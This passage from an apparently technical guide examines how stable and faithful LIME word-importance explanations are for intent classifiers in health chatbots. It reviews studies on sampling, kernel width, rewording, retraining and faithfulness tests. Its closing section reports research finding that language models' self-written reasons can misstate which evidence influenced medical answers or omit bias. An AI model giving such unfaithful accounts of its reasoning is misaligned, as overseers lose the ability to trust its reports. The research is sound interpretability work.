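The symptom descriptions are the closest to what a health chatbot receives, and their explanations were the least stable when LIME was simply rerun. An overlap of 0.76 means that about seven runs in ten swap one of the top three words, if no run swaps more than one. The other two networks did better on the same texts, with 0.88 for DistilBERT and 0.85 for BERT. The symptom classifier has 21 possible diagnoses, while the other two tasks have two labels each. This may contribute to the instability, though Burger and colleagues leave the cause open. VIRA has 181 intents, so its developers shouldn't assume that their explanations would be as stable as those for the tweets.

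#### What the convergence theorem guarantees

More samples should make the explanation settle down, and Mardaoui and Garreau proved that it does. Their concentration theorem guarantees that, with enough samples, the word weights will very probably lie close to the fixed values that their formulas predict. "Enough" means at least

*n* = 2⁹ · 70⁴ · *M*² · *d*⁹ · e^(10/ν²) · log(8*d*/η) / ε²

where *M* is the largest output of the classifier (1 for a probability), *d* is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width, ε is the acceptable error and η is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. (The theorem has a second condition, but it is weaker whenever *M* is 1.)

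For the message "fever after second jab", with the default kernel width ν of 0.25, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the theorem requires about 6 × 10⁸⁷ samples, but LIME has only 15 different texts to sample. The exponential factor alone is e¹⁶⁰, or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. An unlimited kernel width reduces that factor to 1, but the theorem still requires 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. The number also grows with the ninth power of the message's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 512.

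The bound is so loose because the proof assumes the worst case at each step. Least squares can magnify small sampling errors, and the proof caps the magnification at 70 · *d*^(3/2) · e^(5/(2ν²)). For this message the cap is about 10²⁰, while the true magnification is about 64. The formula for the sample count raises this cap to the fourth power. So the theorem establishes that the weights converge, but it is useless for choosing a sample count. Mardaoui and Garreau acknowledge that the number it gives can be unreasonably large.

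Their experiments are more helpful. The weights were already close to the predicted values with the default 5,000 samples and slightly closer with 8,000, but they varied wildly with 50. A text with a larger vocabulary did no worse, although the theorem suggests that texts with more words should. These results cover only small decision trees and linear models, and the symptom results show that explanations of a neural network can be less stable.

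The equations that produced the weight of 0.64 for "fever" in the toy example can also be used to calculate how much that weight varies between seeds. Its standard deviation is about 0.009 with 5,000 samples and about 0.03 with 500. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample count, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

### LIME's settings

No amount of sampling removes the effect of the kernel width, because each width has its own fixed values for the weights to converge to. For the toy classifier, the formulas give these values (without the small ridge penalty):

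| Kernel width ν | Value in the code | Weight of "fever" and of "jab" | Weight of "after" and of "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 0.25 (default) | 25 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Unlimited | very large | 0.42 | −0.08 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but a developer who widened the kernel and saw the weight of "fever" fall from 0.64 to 0.42 might conclude that the word had become less important to it. This drop is more than twenty times the standard deviation between seeds, so a developer who varied only the seed would miss the larger effect.

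The order of the words stays the same in this example, but in others even the sign of a weight can change. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of "came" in one text against the kernel width and found that it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Word highlights would therefore show "came" in one colour at about 0.1 and in the opposite colour at the default width. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. Their results for a small decision tree are more encouraging. The important words had the same order at widths of 0.05 and 0.35, and their weights changed only slightly, though they varied more between runs with the narrower kernel.

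Some dependence on the width can be acceptable, partly because wide and narrow neighbourhoods can reveal different things. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data in which some features mattered everywhere and others only in one region. With its default neighbourhood, LIME mostly picked the features that mattered everywhere. When they shrank the neighbourhood to a tenth for a point in one region, LIME picked the three features that mattered there. The data were tables of numbers, which LIME samples differently from text, but the same trade-off applies to text. With a narrow kernel, the explanation describes how the classifier behaves when one or two words are missing, while a wide kernel also brings in texts with hardly any words left. The narrow version is usually more relevant for a chatbot, since users seldom send messages with most of the words missing.

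A developer can check this by repeating the explanation at, say, half and double the default kernel width. If a word keeps its sign and approximate rank, the developer can report it with more confidence. A word that changes sign, like "came", probably shouldn't be in an explanation for users. The same test works for other settings, such as whether LIME deletes or masks words.

### Small rewordings of the message

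Two users with the same problem may write "fever after second jab" and "fever after 2nd shot". If both get the side-effects answer, a developer would hope to see "fever" at the top of both explanations.

Several studies have looked for cases where the explanation does not stay the same. In 2023 experiments, Burger and colleagues used software that replaced a few words with near-synonyms. It did not change the words with the most weight in the explanation, and it kept only replacements that preserved the prediction. In one message about a skin rash and joint pain, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh in the explanation, while the predicted diagnosis stayed the same.

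That alarming example should be read alongside the table above. For the symptom descriptions, just rerunning LIME on the same text lowered the top-3 overlap to 0.76. Random replacements gave a similar 0.77, and harmful replacements lowered it to 0.67. So most of the change a developer would see after rewording a symptom message might occur without any rewording. For the tweets, most of the change came from the replacements, since a rerun kept 93% of the top words and random replacements kept only 79%. The software also made the texts less natural, so its results describe a bad case more than a typical one.

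How often rewording changes the explanation depends heavily on the similarity measure. In 2025, Burger and colleagues used the symptom descriptions and DistilBERT to count how often the software could reduce the similarity of two explanations to 50% without changing the diagnosis. They then repeated the count, treating similar words as partial matches.

| Measure | Success rate | Success rate with partial credit for similar words |
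|---|---|---|
| Same word in the same position (the paper's version of Kendall's tau) | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (distance moved in the ranking) | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

LIME's explanations usually appear stable under rewording when compared using RBO, but hardly ever when compared using the Jaccard index. The first measure in the table is so strict that LIME's own noise can produce a difference, as the paper points out. An earlier study by Sinha and colleagues (2021) used only 500 samples per explanation, which the 2023 paper argues made LIME look much less stable than it is. A figure for instability under rewording therefore means little unless it is reported with the measure, the number of samples and a baseline from rerunning LIME on the unchanged text.

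#### Is the classifier or LIME to blame?

When a rewording changes the explanation but not the intent, the classifier may have started to depend on different words, or LIME may have exaggerated a minor change. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to distinguish these causes in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*. They added noise either to the classifier's internal representation of the words or to its output probabilities, and compared the resulting explanations. One of their four datasets, TREC, consists of short questions in six classes and so resembles intent classification.

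The explanations changed more as noise on the input side increased, but noise on the output side left the ranking and the top five words unchanged, for LIME and for two methods that estimate SHAP values. Tang and colleagues conclude that the classifier is probably the main source of the instability. They also simulated LIME's regression with 200 samples and 20 words, and found that it magnified errors by far less than the usual threshold for concern.

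The output-side result is surprisingly good, given that the noise had a variance of up to 1, which is enormous for a probability. Fresh noise of that size on each query should have scrambled the ranking. If every query received the same disturbance, the probabilities would all have been shifted and rescaled together, and least squares would have returned the same ranking even if LIME was fragile. The second case seems more likely, and if so, the experiment doesn't show that LIME is stable. It also doesn't measure sampling noise, which Burger and colleagues found to be substantial.

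For short messages, a developer can remove LIME's randomness altogether, as described below, so that any change in the explanation after a rewording reflects a change in the classifier's outputs. For longer messages, the best available check is to compare the change after rewording with the change between reruns on the same message. People who know how users write should supply the rewordings, and the developer should discard any that alter the medical meaning. For example, "fever after second jab" and "fever since second jab" are close enough in meaning, but "fever before second jab" is a different question.

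### Retraining the classifier

Teams retrain intent classifiers when they add intents or collect new messages. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce classifiers that agree on nearly every message but reach their answers differently.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much explanations vary by fine-tuning 200 models for each dataset with identical settings but different random seeds. The seed controlled the order of the training examples, which neurons were temporarily switched off during training, and the starting values of the last layer. They kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and messages on which all of those models agreed. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network to each word. Unlike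 LIME, this method has no random component, so any difference between two explanations must come from the models.

Their measure correlates each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the simplest task, ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James", and the explanations agreed almost perfectly. In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so sentences in the second class shared only the absence of "John". Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every sentence correctly.

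Some chatbot intents resemble the second class. Messages that fit none of the listed intents have no typical words, whereas a message about a pain reliever will usually name one. If a chatbot has a separate "none of these" intent, the explanations for that intent will probably change more with each retraining than those for the other intents.

The kind of task affected the explanations' stability most. Explanations for astrophysics and mathematics abstracts, which differ greatly in vocabulary, were more stable than those for French press articles that the models sorted into news and opinion. Word order had the smallest effect, and shuffling the words made the explanations only slightly less stable. Intents such as general side effects and second-shot side effects share most of their vocabulary, so their explanations are likely to be closer in stability to those for the news and opinion articles.

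Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared 100 retrained models with 42 French speakers who highlighted the words behind their own judgments of whether ten texts were news or opinion. The people agreed with each other more than the models did on the most important words, but less when every word was counted. Because people also disagree, some disagreement among models doesn't mean that something has gone wrong, but it does limit what a developer can infer from one model. If LIME finds that VIRA's classifier depends on the word "after", that may no longer be true once the classifier is retrained.

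A developer can test for this by training the classifier several times with different seeds, explaining the same messages with each copy, and looking for words that rank near the top each time. If "after" is important in nearly every copy, the training data are the likely cause. If it is important in only one, retraining may remove it by chance, but may also introduce something else.

### A routine for checking an explanation

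For one message, the checks can go in this order:

1. Record the sample count, kernel width and other settings, then run LIME ten times with different seeds.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each word's weight. A 95% interval for the settled weight is the mean ± 2.26 · *s*/√10, where *s* is the standard deviation over the ten runs.
3. Compare the top-*K* lists for all 45 pairs of runs, and average both the overlap and the RBO.
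4. If the averages are low and the cause isn't a tie, use four times as many samples and repeat.
5. Once the seed has little effect, vary the kernel width, then the wording, and finally the trained copy of the classifier, one at a time.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of LIME on images, averages over all pairs of runs in the same way but uses Spearman's rank correlation. This works well in that study because every run scores the same regions. After a rewording, the two lists contain different words, so overlap or RBO is easier to apply.

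Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fever" has a mean weight of 0.30 over ten runs, "jab" has 0.28, and both have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each interval extends about 0.014 either side of its mean, so the two overlap. It would be safer to report the words as joint first than to rank "fever" above "jab". The intervals cover only variation between seeds. A different kernel width would change the means but leave the intervals just as narrow.

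None of these studies gives a stability threshold that developers could adopt. A reasonable threshold depends on how the explanation will be used. Developers looking for faults can tolerate some changes between runs in which words rank fourth and fifth. If users will see two highlighted words, those two should be the same in almost every run.

### Stabilised versions of LIME

The easiest remedy is to fix the random seed, which makes every run identical. This only hides the instability, because LIME could still produce a different explanation with another seed.

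Averaging several runs reduces the noise. The average of ten runs of 5,000 samples has about a third of the spread of one such run. A single run of 50,000 samples would have roughly the same spread, but the ten runs also provide the intervals. Both approaches need 50,000 queries. At the speeds that Rodrigues and Vas measured, these take two minutes with a fine-tuned RoBERTa and nearly 14 hours with Claude Haiku 4.5 if they run one after another. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants, describes this as a general trade-off in which greater stability often means lower efficiency.

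S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang proposed in 2021, tries to use extra queries only where they are needed. Each time it selects a word, it runs a statistical test of whether that word is reliably ahead of the next-best one, and draws more samples if it isn't. This works well when one word is clearly ahead. If two words are truly tied, like "fever" and "jab", more samples won't separate them, so the procedure needs a limit on how many it draws.

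Other variants change how LIME chooses its samples. DLIME, from 2019, replaces random samples with similar cases from the training data, which makes the result fully repeatable. It was designed for tables of patient data, though. Real messages similar to "fever after second jab" would differ from that message in many words at once, so they would show little about the effect of any one word. *Green LIME* (2025) attributes the instability to random sampling and aims to avoid the heavy computation of remedies that run LIME many times. It uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose informative samples instead.

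For short chat messages, a developer can more simply query the classifier once on every version of the message, instead of sampling, and fit the surrogate to all of them. To match ordinary LIME, the developer weights each text with *s* deleted words by the usual sample weight for *s* deletions, divided by the number of texts with *s* deletions. In the toy example, each text with one missing word gets a weight of 0.866/4 = 0.217, each with two gets 0.503/6 = 0.084, and so on. The result is what random sampling would approach as the number of samples grows, and it doesn't depend on the seed. This method requires a few lines of code outside the lime package and a classifier that always returns the same probabilities for the same text, which a prompted language model may not do.

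A stable explanation can still be wrong. In the toy example, full enumeration gives "after" the same spurious weight of −0.08 every time, because better sampling doesn't fix the surrogate's poor fit. Similarly, in the experiment with "John", no word in the second class carried any information, yet the explanations from different models still agreed at about 0.7. They gave the most weight to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

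## Checking whether the explanation is true to the classifier

Nobody has a list of the words that a neural network classifier like VIRA's RoBERTa really used, so we can't check whether an explanation has the right words by comparing it with such a list.

*Why Should I Trust You?* tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words behind each prediction were known. The classifiers were sparse logistic regression models and decision trees, trained to separate positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs and limited to at most 10 words per review. LIME then chose 10 words to explain the prediction for each test review. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the models used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction.

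That is good evidence about small models, but not about RoBERTa. The test models' predictions depended only on which words were present, so a review with half its words missing was as normal an input as an intact one. The models also used so few words that a ten-word explanation could include them all. Neither is true of RoBERTa. The test conditions also favoured LIME. The team tuned its settings by cross-validation, used 15,000 samples instead of the default 5,000, and measured recall, which doesn't penalise an explanation for including irrelevant words.

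The paper itself warns that a linear surrogate may not be faithful if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the message. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, lightweight surrogates that mimic today's largest models are hard to train in practice.

### Combinations of words

As the toy classifier showed, a surrogate with one weight per word can't represent a rule that depends on two words appearing together. That classifier requires both "fever" and "jab". For "fever after second jab", the surrogate predicts 0.77 instead of 1, with weights of 0.64 each for "fever" and "jab" and −0.08 each for "after" and "second".

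Suppose instead that either "fever" or "jab" were enough. The rule's output is then *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ mark the presence of "fever" and "jab" and *z*₁*z*₂ is the old rule. LIME's explanations are linear in the model, so the new weights follow by subtraction. "Fever" and "jab" each get 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and "after" and "second" each get 0.08. For the full message the surrogate now predicts 1.23, which is impossible for a probability.

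The word highlights would look much the same under both rules, with "fever" and "jab" standing out. But a developer may well want to know what happens to a message that mentions a fever and no jab. That message loses the side-effects intent if the classifier needs both words, but keeps it if either is enough. The lower weight of 0.36 doesn't show which rule the classifier follows, because a word with a modest effect of its own could have the same weight.

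A developer can test how the classifier uses "fever" and "jab" by deleting each word alone, then both together. If deleting either word alone removes the intent, the classifier needs both. If only deleting both does, either word is enough. Real probabilities rarely drop from 1 to 0, but the comparison still shows whether the two words depend on each other or can substitute for each other.

### Messages that no user would write

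LIME builds its explanation from the classifier's outputs on copies of a message with words removed. Some copies, such as "fever second jab", look like ordinary chat messages, but others, such as "after second", don't resemble anything in the training data. The classifier still returns a probability for these unfamiliar copies, which may be a poor guide to how it classifies real messages.

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, measured the problem with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on 717 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity. For each post, they took some of LIME's perturbed samples and an equal number of the most similar training posts. They then used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of texts differed systematically (data shift) and whether the classifier's outputs for them did (label shift).

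| Texts in each set | Posts with data shift | Posts with label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 97% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

Some of the rise down the columns comes from the larger sets themselves, since a statistical test detects smaller differences when it has more data. The comparison also gets less fair as the sets grow, because the 200 "most similar" posts are nearly a fifth of the training data and many of them won't be very similar. LIME also needs some label shift, because there would be nothing to explain if deleting words never changed the outputs. The data shift is harder to dismiss, since it shows up for more than half of the posts even when each set has only two texts.

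Rahnama and Boström suggest sampling real training texts near the message instead, which has the same drawback for short chat messages as DLIME.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured how deleting words affects the accuracy of BERT, the relative of RoBERTa that most of these studies use. They tested BERT classifiers on film reviews, on whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, and on questions about a longer passage. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. LIME's samples, which lose half their words on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points.

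Part of this drop is expected, because a review that has lost its only word of praise no longer contains the evidence that it was positive. LIME also reduces the problem by giving less weight to samples with more words removed. For a long text at the default kernel width, samples missing more than half their words make up about half of all samples but carry only around 18% of the total weight.

#### Filling the gaps

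Pham and colleagues also tried to make LIME's samples more natural by filling each gap with the word BERT predicts is most likely, but this helped a little at most. The resulting explanations scored slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME's on remove-and-retrain, a test described below. They agreed slightly less with the words people had highlighted, with an F1 score of 0.557 against 0.568.

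A possible reason is that a language model often puts the deleted word back. In "hot air balloons", BERT restores "air" with a probability of 0.99. Pham and colleagues found that this makes a related method, input marginalization, assign almost no weight to predictable words, even after they replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. In "side effects after my jab", a language model would probably restore "side" almost every time, so an explanation made this way could give "side" little weight even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

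*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps left by deleted words while keeping the other words exactly as they are. The model writes 20 samples per text. It is instructed to preserve the predicted class in half of them and, in the other half, to push the prediction towards a different class without using synonyms of important deleted words. LIME-LLM beat ordinary LIME by 34% to 135% on three datasets of 50 texts each.

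Mihaila and colleagues scored the explanations against words that people had highlighted, so this is a gain in plausibility, though they call it fidelity. The comparison with LIME also looks unfair. On CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM scored 0.598, which puts LIME at about 0.25. A random ranking of the words would score about 0.5 on their measure, ROC-AUC, so LIME's much lower score suggests that its weights had the wrong sign. This may be because LIME explains class 1 by default, which in CoLA means "acceptable", while all the test sentences were unacceptable. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, though the default for text is 25.

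Filling gaps also changes what the weights mean. If the language model replaces "fever" with "headache", VIRA's classifier would probably still choose side effects, and "fever" would get a low weight. That weight correctly describes how the classifier treats the two realistic messages, but it measures the effect of mentioning fever rather than headache, whereas deletion measures the effect of mentioning fever rather than no symptom at all. A developer should decide which comparison matters before choosing a method.

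A developer could also build a classifier that recognises perturbed samples and behaves well only on those. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that LIME is vulnerable to such attacks.

### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently, which is another reason for doubt. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered such disagreements. They usually meant that the top words, their order or their signs differed. Almost none expected the weights to match, since LIME and SHAP define their weights differently.

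The team then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For text, they explained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, that sorted news sentences into four topics. They compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, and for most pairs of methods fewer than 10% were the same word in the same position. This measure is strict because one extra word at the top moves all the others down. Rank correlation over all the words, a more forgiving measure, was 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. The methods disagreed more on text than on tables with few columns, so they may well agree more on four-word messages than on these news sentences.

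*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of explanation methods disagreeing about the same word. In one film review, one gradient-based method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and LIME and another method gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could cite these scores as evidence for or against that suspicion.

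LIME's 0.64 for "fever" and SHAP's 0.5 are both correct by their own definitions, so the disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong. But it is a problem for a developer who has to act on one of the two values. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

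Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the classifier either. LIME and SHAP both delete words from messages, and the broken messages could distort both explanations in the same way. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains classifiers so that explanation methods agree more about them. This makes it less likely that developers will have to choose between conflicting explanations, but the shared explanation may still be wrong.

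### Tests of faithfulness

Since methods can't vouch for each other, researchers have developed tests that compare an explanation with the classifier's behaviour.

#### Local fit

The most direct test is how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the perturbed samples. LIME already minimises the weighted squared error, and dividing this by the variation in the outputs gives a score that is easier to read:

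*R*² = 1 − Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² / Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *f̄*)²

The symbols are the same as in LIME's loss, plus *f̄* for the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In the toy example, *R*² is 0.79 if the classifier needs both words and 0.47 if either is enough. The typical error is about 0.22 in both cases, so the second score is lower only because the outputs vary less.

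Rahnama and Boström measure the fit for one text at a time:

fidelity = 1 / (|*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| + 1)

For the full toy message under the "both" rule, the score is 1/1.23, or 0.81. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, the score can't fall below 0.5, so 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds. They considered the average fidelity for the newsgroup posts hardly better than random.

Local fit is measured on perturbed samples, so a surrogate can fit these broken messages perfectly and still be wrong about real ones. A surrogate with a poor fit can also give a useful explanation. The toy surrogate is off by 0.23 on the full message, but it still gives the right two words. *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests showing the estimated fit to the user. The estimate is probably more useful to a developer, because a poor fit may mean that the words are acting in combination.

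#### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

These tests use only the explanation's top words, the rationale *r*, and ignore the exact weights. For a message *x* and a predicted intent *j*,

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)_j − *m*(*x* without *r*)_j

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)_j − *m*(*r* alone)_j

where *m*( )_j is the classifier's probability for that intent. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that deleting the rationale lowers the probability a lot. With sufficiency, confusingly, low is good. It means that the rationale alone keeps the probability close to its original level. The toy example shows what the two scores can and can't detect.

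| Rationale | Rule | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fever", "jab" | both needed | 1 | 0 |
| "fever", "jab" | either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| "fever" | both needed | 1 | 1 |
| "fever" | either is enough | 0 | 0 |

The two-word rationale gets perfect scores under both rules, so the developer can't tell from the two tests how the words combine. Testing "fever" on its own distinguishes the rules. For a short message, this needs no extra queries if the developer has already queried every version of it.

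Both scores depend on the length of the rationale. Deleting more words usually lowers the probability further, so explanations must be the same length to be compared fairly. A random set of words of that length is a useful baseline.

Both tests also assume that the classifier's output is meaningful when words are missing from the text. They therefore favour methods like LIME, which choose their words by making the same kind of deletion. Pham and colleagues demonstrated this bias with two simpler methods, one that deletes a word to find its weight and one that replaces it using BERT. On the same classifier and reviews, the deleting method scored better when the test deleted the top words, and the replacing method scored better when the test replaced them using BERT. Deletion tests alone therefore can't establish that LIME is more faithful than a method that doesn't delete words.

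#### Remove-and-retrain

Remove-and-retrain tries to avoid broken texts by making them normal. The experimenter explains every text in the training and test data, deletes the top *N*% of words from each, trains a new classifier on what is left, and measures

accuracy drop = accuracy with all words − accuracy after removal and retraining

The new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, so the gaps alone shouldn't lower its accuracy much. If accuracy falls sharply, the deleted words carried information that the remaining words don't. On film reviews, accuracy in Pham and colleagues' test was 92.6% before any words were removed. Removing a random 10% of the words lowered it to 89.2%, while removing the top 10% according to the simple deleting method lowered it to 74.6%.

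The weakness of this test is that it measures the accuracy of a retrained classifier, so the result depends as much on the data as on the original classifier. Suppose VIRA's classifier relies entirely on "fever", but most messages with "fever" also mention "temperature". When "fever" is removed, the new classifier learns to use "temperature" and accuracy hardly drops, so a correct explanation looks bad.

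It also takes a lot of computing time. VIRA has 5,169 training phrasings, so making 5,000 queries for each means about 26 million queries, which would take 17 hours at the speed Rodrigues and Vas measured for RoBERTa. Reusing stored answers for short messages would cut this a lot. Krishna and colleagues point out that people often need explanations for models they have no access to. They can't retrain those models.

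#### Planting words with a known effect

Bastings and colleagues instead created datasets in which they knew which words decided the label. They inserted made-up words into some film reviews and toxic comments from existing datasets, and set the labels according to a rule about those words. In the simplest rule, one word decides the label. In another, a word counts only if a second made-up word is also present, as with "fever" and "jab". In a third, the order of two words decides the label.

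They then trained BERT and an LSTM on the mixture. These models correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted words, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, no better than guessing. The models trained on the mixture must therefore have been using the planted words, so a faithful explanation has to rank those words highest. An explanation's score is the share of its top one or two words that were planted.

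Bastings and colleagues tested LIME alongside three families of gradient-based methods. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules, while a method often considered too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small choices, such as whether a method explains the probabilities or the raw scores behind them, could change the results significantly. A chatbot team would therefore learn most by repeating the test on its own classifier with the LIME settings it plans to use.

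This test is limited because planted rules are simpler than anything a classifier learns from real messages. LIME could find a made-up word that alone determines the predicted intent and still miss five ordinary words that each contribute a little. But if LIME misses even the made-up word, a developer has good reason not to use it.

### The ATIS and SNIPS study

Most of this evidence comes from reviews and news, but Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested intent classifiers in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*. They used ATIS, the flight enquiries from the first section, which has 21 intents, and SNIPS, which has seven, such as booking a restaurant and playing music.

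To check the explanations, the researchers used a program to mark the words that ought to explain each intent in about 21,000 messages. The program found the main verb and the words attached to it, such as its object. In "Where can I watch the television show The Private Affairs of Bel Ami?" it marked "watch television show". To test the marking, three language experts saw only the marked words of 200 messages from each dataset and chose the intent. They were right 96.3% of the time for ATIS and 97.8% for SNIPS.

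Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya then trained several classifiers and explained them with integrated gradients and with LIME, taking the top five words from each explanation. Token F1 measures how well those five words match the marked words.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Token F1 (integrated gradients / LIME) | Comprehensiveness (integrated gradients / LIME) | Sufficiency (integrated gradients / LIME) |
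|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS, LSTM | 93.2% | 0.234 / 0.182 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.001 / −0.06 |
| ATIS, BERT | 97.2% | 0.315 / 0.260 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.09 |
| ATIS, RoBERTa | 97.6% | 0.323 / 0.253 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| SNIPS, BERT | 98.3% | 0.412 / 0.370 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.008 / 0.005 |
| SNIPS, RoBERTa | 98.5% | 0.413 / 0.360 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.20 |

BERT classifies 97.2% of the flight enquiries correctly, but its token F1 is only 0.315 with integrated gradients and 0.26 with LIME. The ATIS messages have 4.2 marked words on average, so these scores mean that fewer than two of the top five words are marked. "Show me the flights from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles on Thursday" has 11 words. If four of them were marked, five words picked at random would score higher, about 0.40. The classifiers may rely on other words, or the scoring may be faulty, perhaps because BERT splits rare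 words into pieces.

Even taken at face value, a low overlap doesn't make the explanation unfaithful. The program marked the words without reference to the classifier, so token F1 measures plausibility. In one message, a user asks how many types of aircraft there are at Charlotte airport. The marked words include "aircraft", but BERT relied on "airport" and wrongly chose the airport intent, which had more training examples. An explanation that puts "airport" first would score worse than one that puts "aircraft" first, but it would be correct and would show the developer why the message was misclassified.

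The last two pairs of columns measure faithfulness. Deleting LIME's top five words lowers BERT's probability for the intent by 0.53 on ATIS, and keeping only those five lowers it by 0.09, so BERT's output depends on them. But five words are nearly half of a typical enquiry, and it's hard to tell how good these results are without scores for random words. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya conclude that LIME is more faithful than integrated gradients, but its lead in comprehensiveness is at most 0.04 for the classifiers in the table, and the test favours LIME because it deletes words, as LIME does.

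They also trained the classifiers to focus on the marked words. For BERT on ATIS, this raised LIME's token F1 from 0.26 to 0.298 but lowered its comprehensiveness from 0.53 to 0.49. An explanation can therefore become more plausible while scoring worse on faithfulness.

### Highlighting patients' messages for doctors

A similar confusion can arise when the words LIME picks out are used for something other than explaining the classifier. Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik (2021), in *Word-level Text Highlighting of Medical Texts for Telehealth Services*, wanted to help doctors on an online chat service quickly find the important parts of patients' messages. Their company partner had 33,699 conversations with labels such as pregnancy, skin or COVID-19. They trained classifiers to predict the label, ran LIME, and highlighted the words with the largest weights.

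Three annotators marked the words that doctors would want to see in 50 test conversations, following guidelines that doctors had written. Each method was scored on how well its words matched the annotators', using PR-AUC, which combines precision and recall over all cut-offs and has a maximum of 1. LIME scored 0.36 with logistic regression and 0.29 with a support vector machine. TF-IDF, which simply picks words that are rare elsewhere, scored 0.40. An LSTM trained directly on annotated highlights scored 0.92.

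These results are weak evidence about LIME's faithfulness, because the guidelines required annotators to mark numbers, body parts and the patient's gender. A doctor needs to know that a fever has lasted six days, but "six days" doesn't help classify a text as skin or pregnancy, so a faithful explanation should leave it out. On a second set of medical texts, where almost all the marked words were medical terms, LIME with logistic regression did better, scoring 0.58 against 0.33 for TF-IDF.

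Ozyegen and colleagues left LIME's results for an LSTM classifier out of their comparison because the weights were spread over many words and matched the highlights much less well. This could be a problem for any chatbot that uses a neural network, since a faithful explanation of such a model may need more than two or three words. They have not yet tested whether any of the highlights help doctors. A health chatbot should label the highlights as the words that decided which answer the user got, because a patient could otherwise take them for the medically important ones.

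### Reasons that language models give for themselves

Some chatbots, such as JUN, use a prompted language model to choose the intent. The model can also write a reason for its choice, such as "the user reports a fever after vaccination". This takes one call to the model, whereas LIME can need up to 5,000. The written reason can also include that the fever and the vaccination matter together, which LIME's surrogate can't represent. But LIME calculates its weights from changes in the model's output, while the written reason is more text from the model and may have little to do with how the model chose the intent.

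*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness in the reasons a model gives. A reason has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model made its decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depends on the reasoning the model wrote out. Neither is guaranteed, and a chatbot that chooses the intent before explaining it can only have explanatory faithfulness.

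Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested the explanations that language models give for their own answers. A second language model changed one piece of information in a question at a time, while keeping the question realistic. If a change affects the answer, that information was influential, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answers to medical questions, and some left out the influence of bias on a test of social bias.

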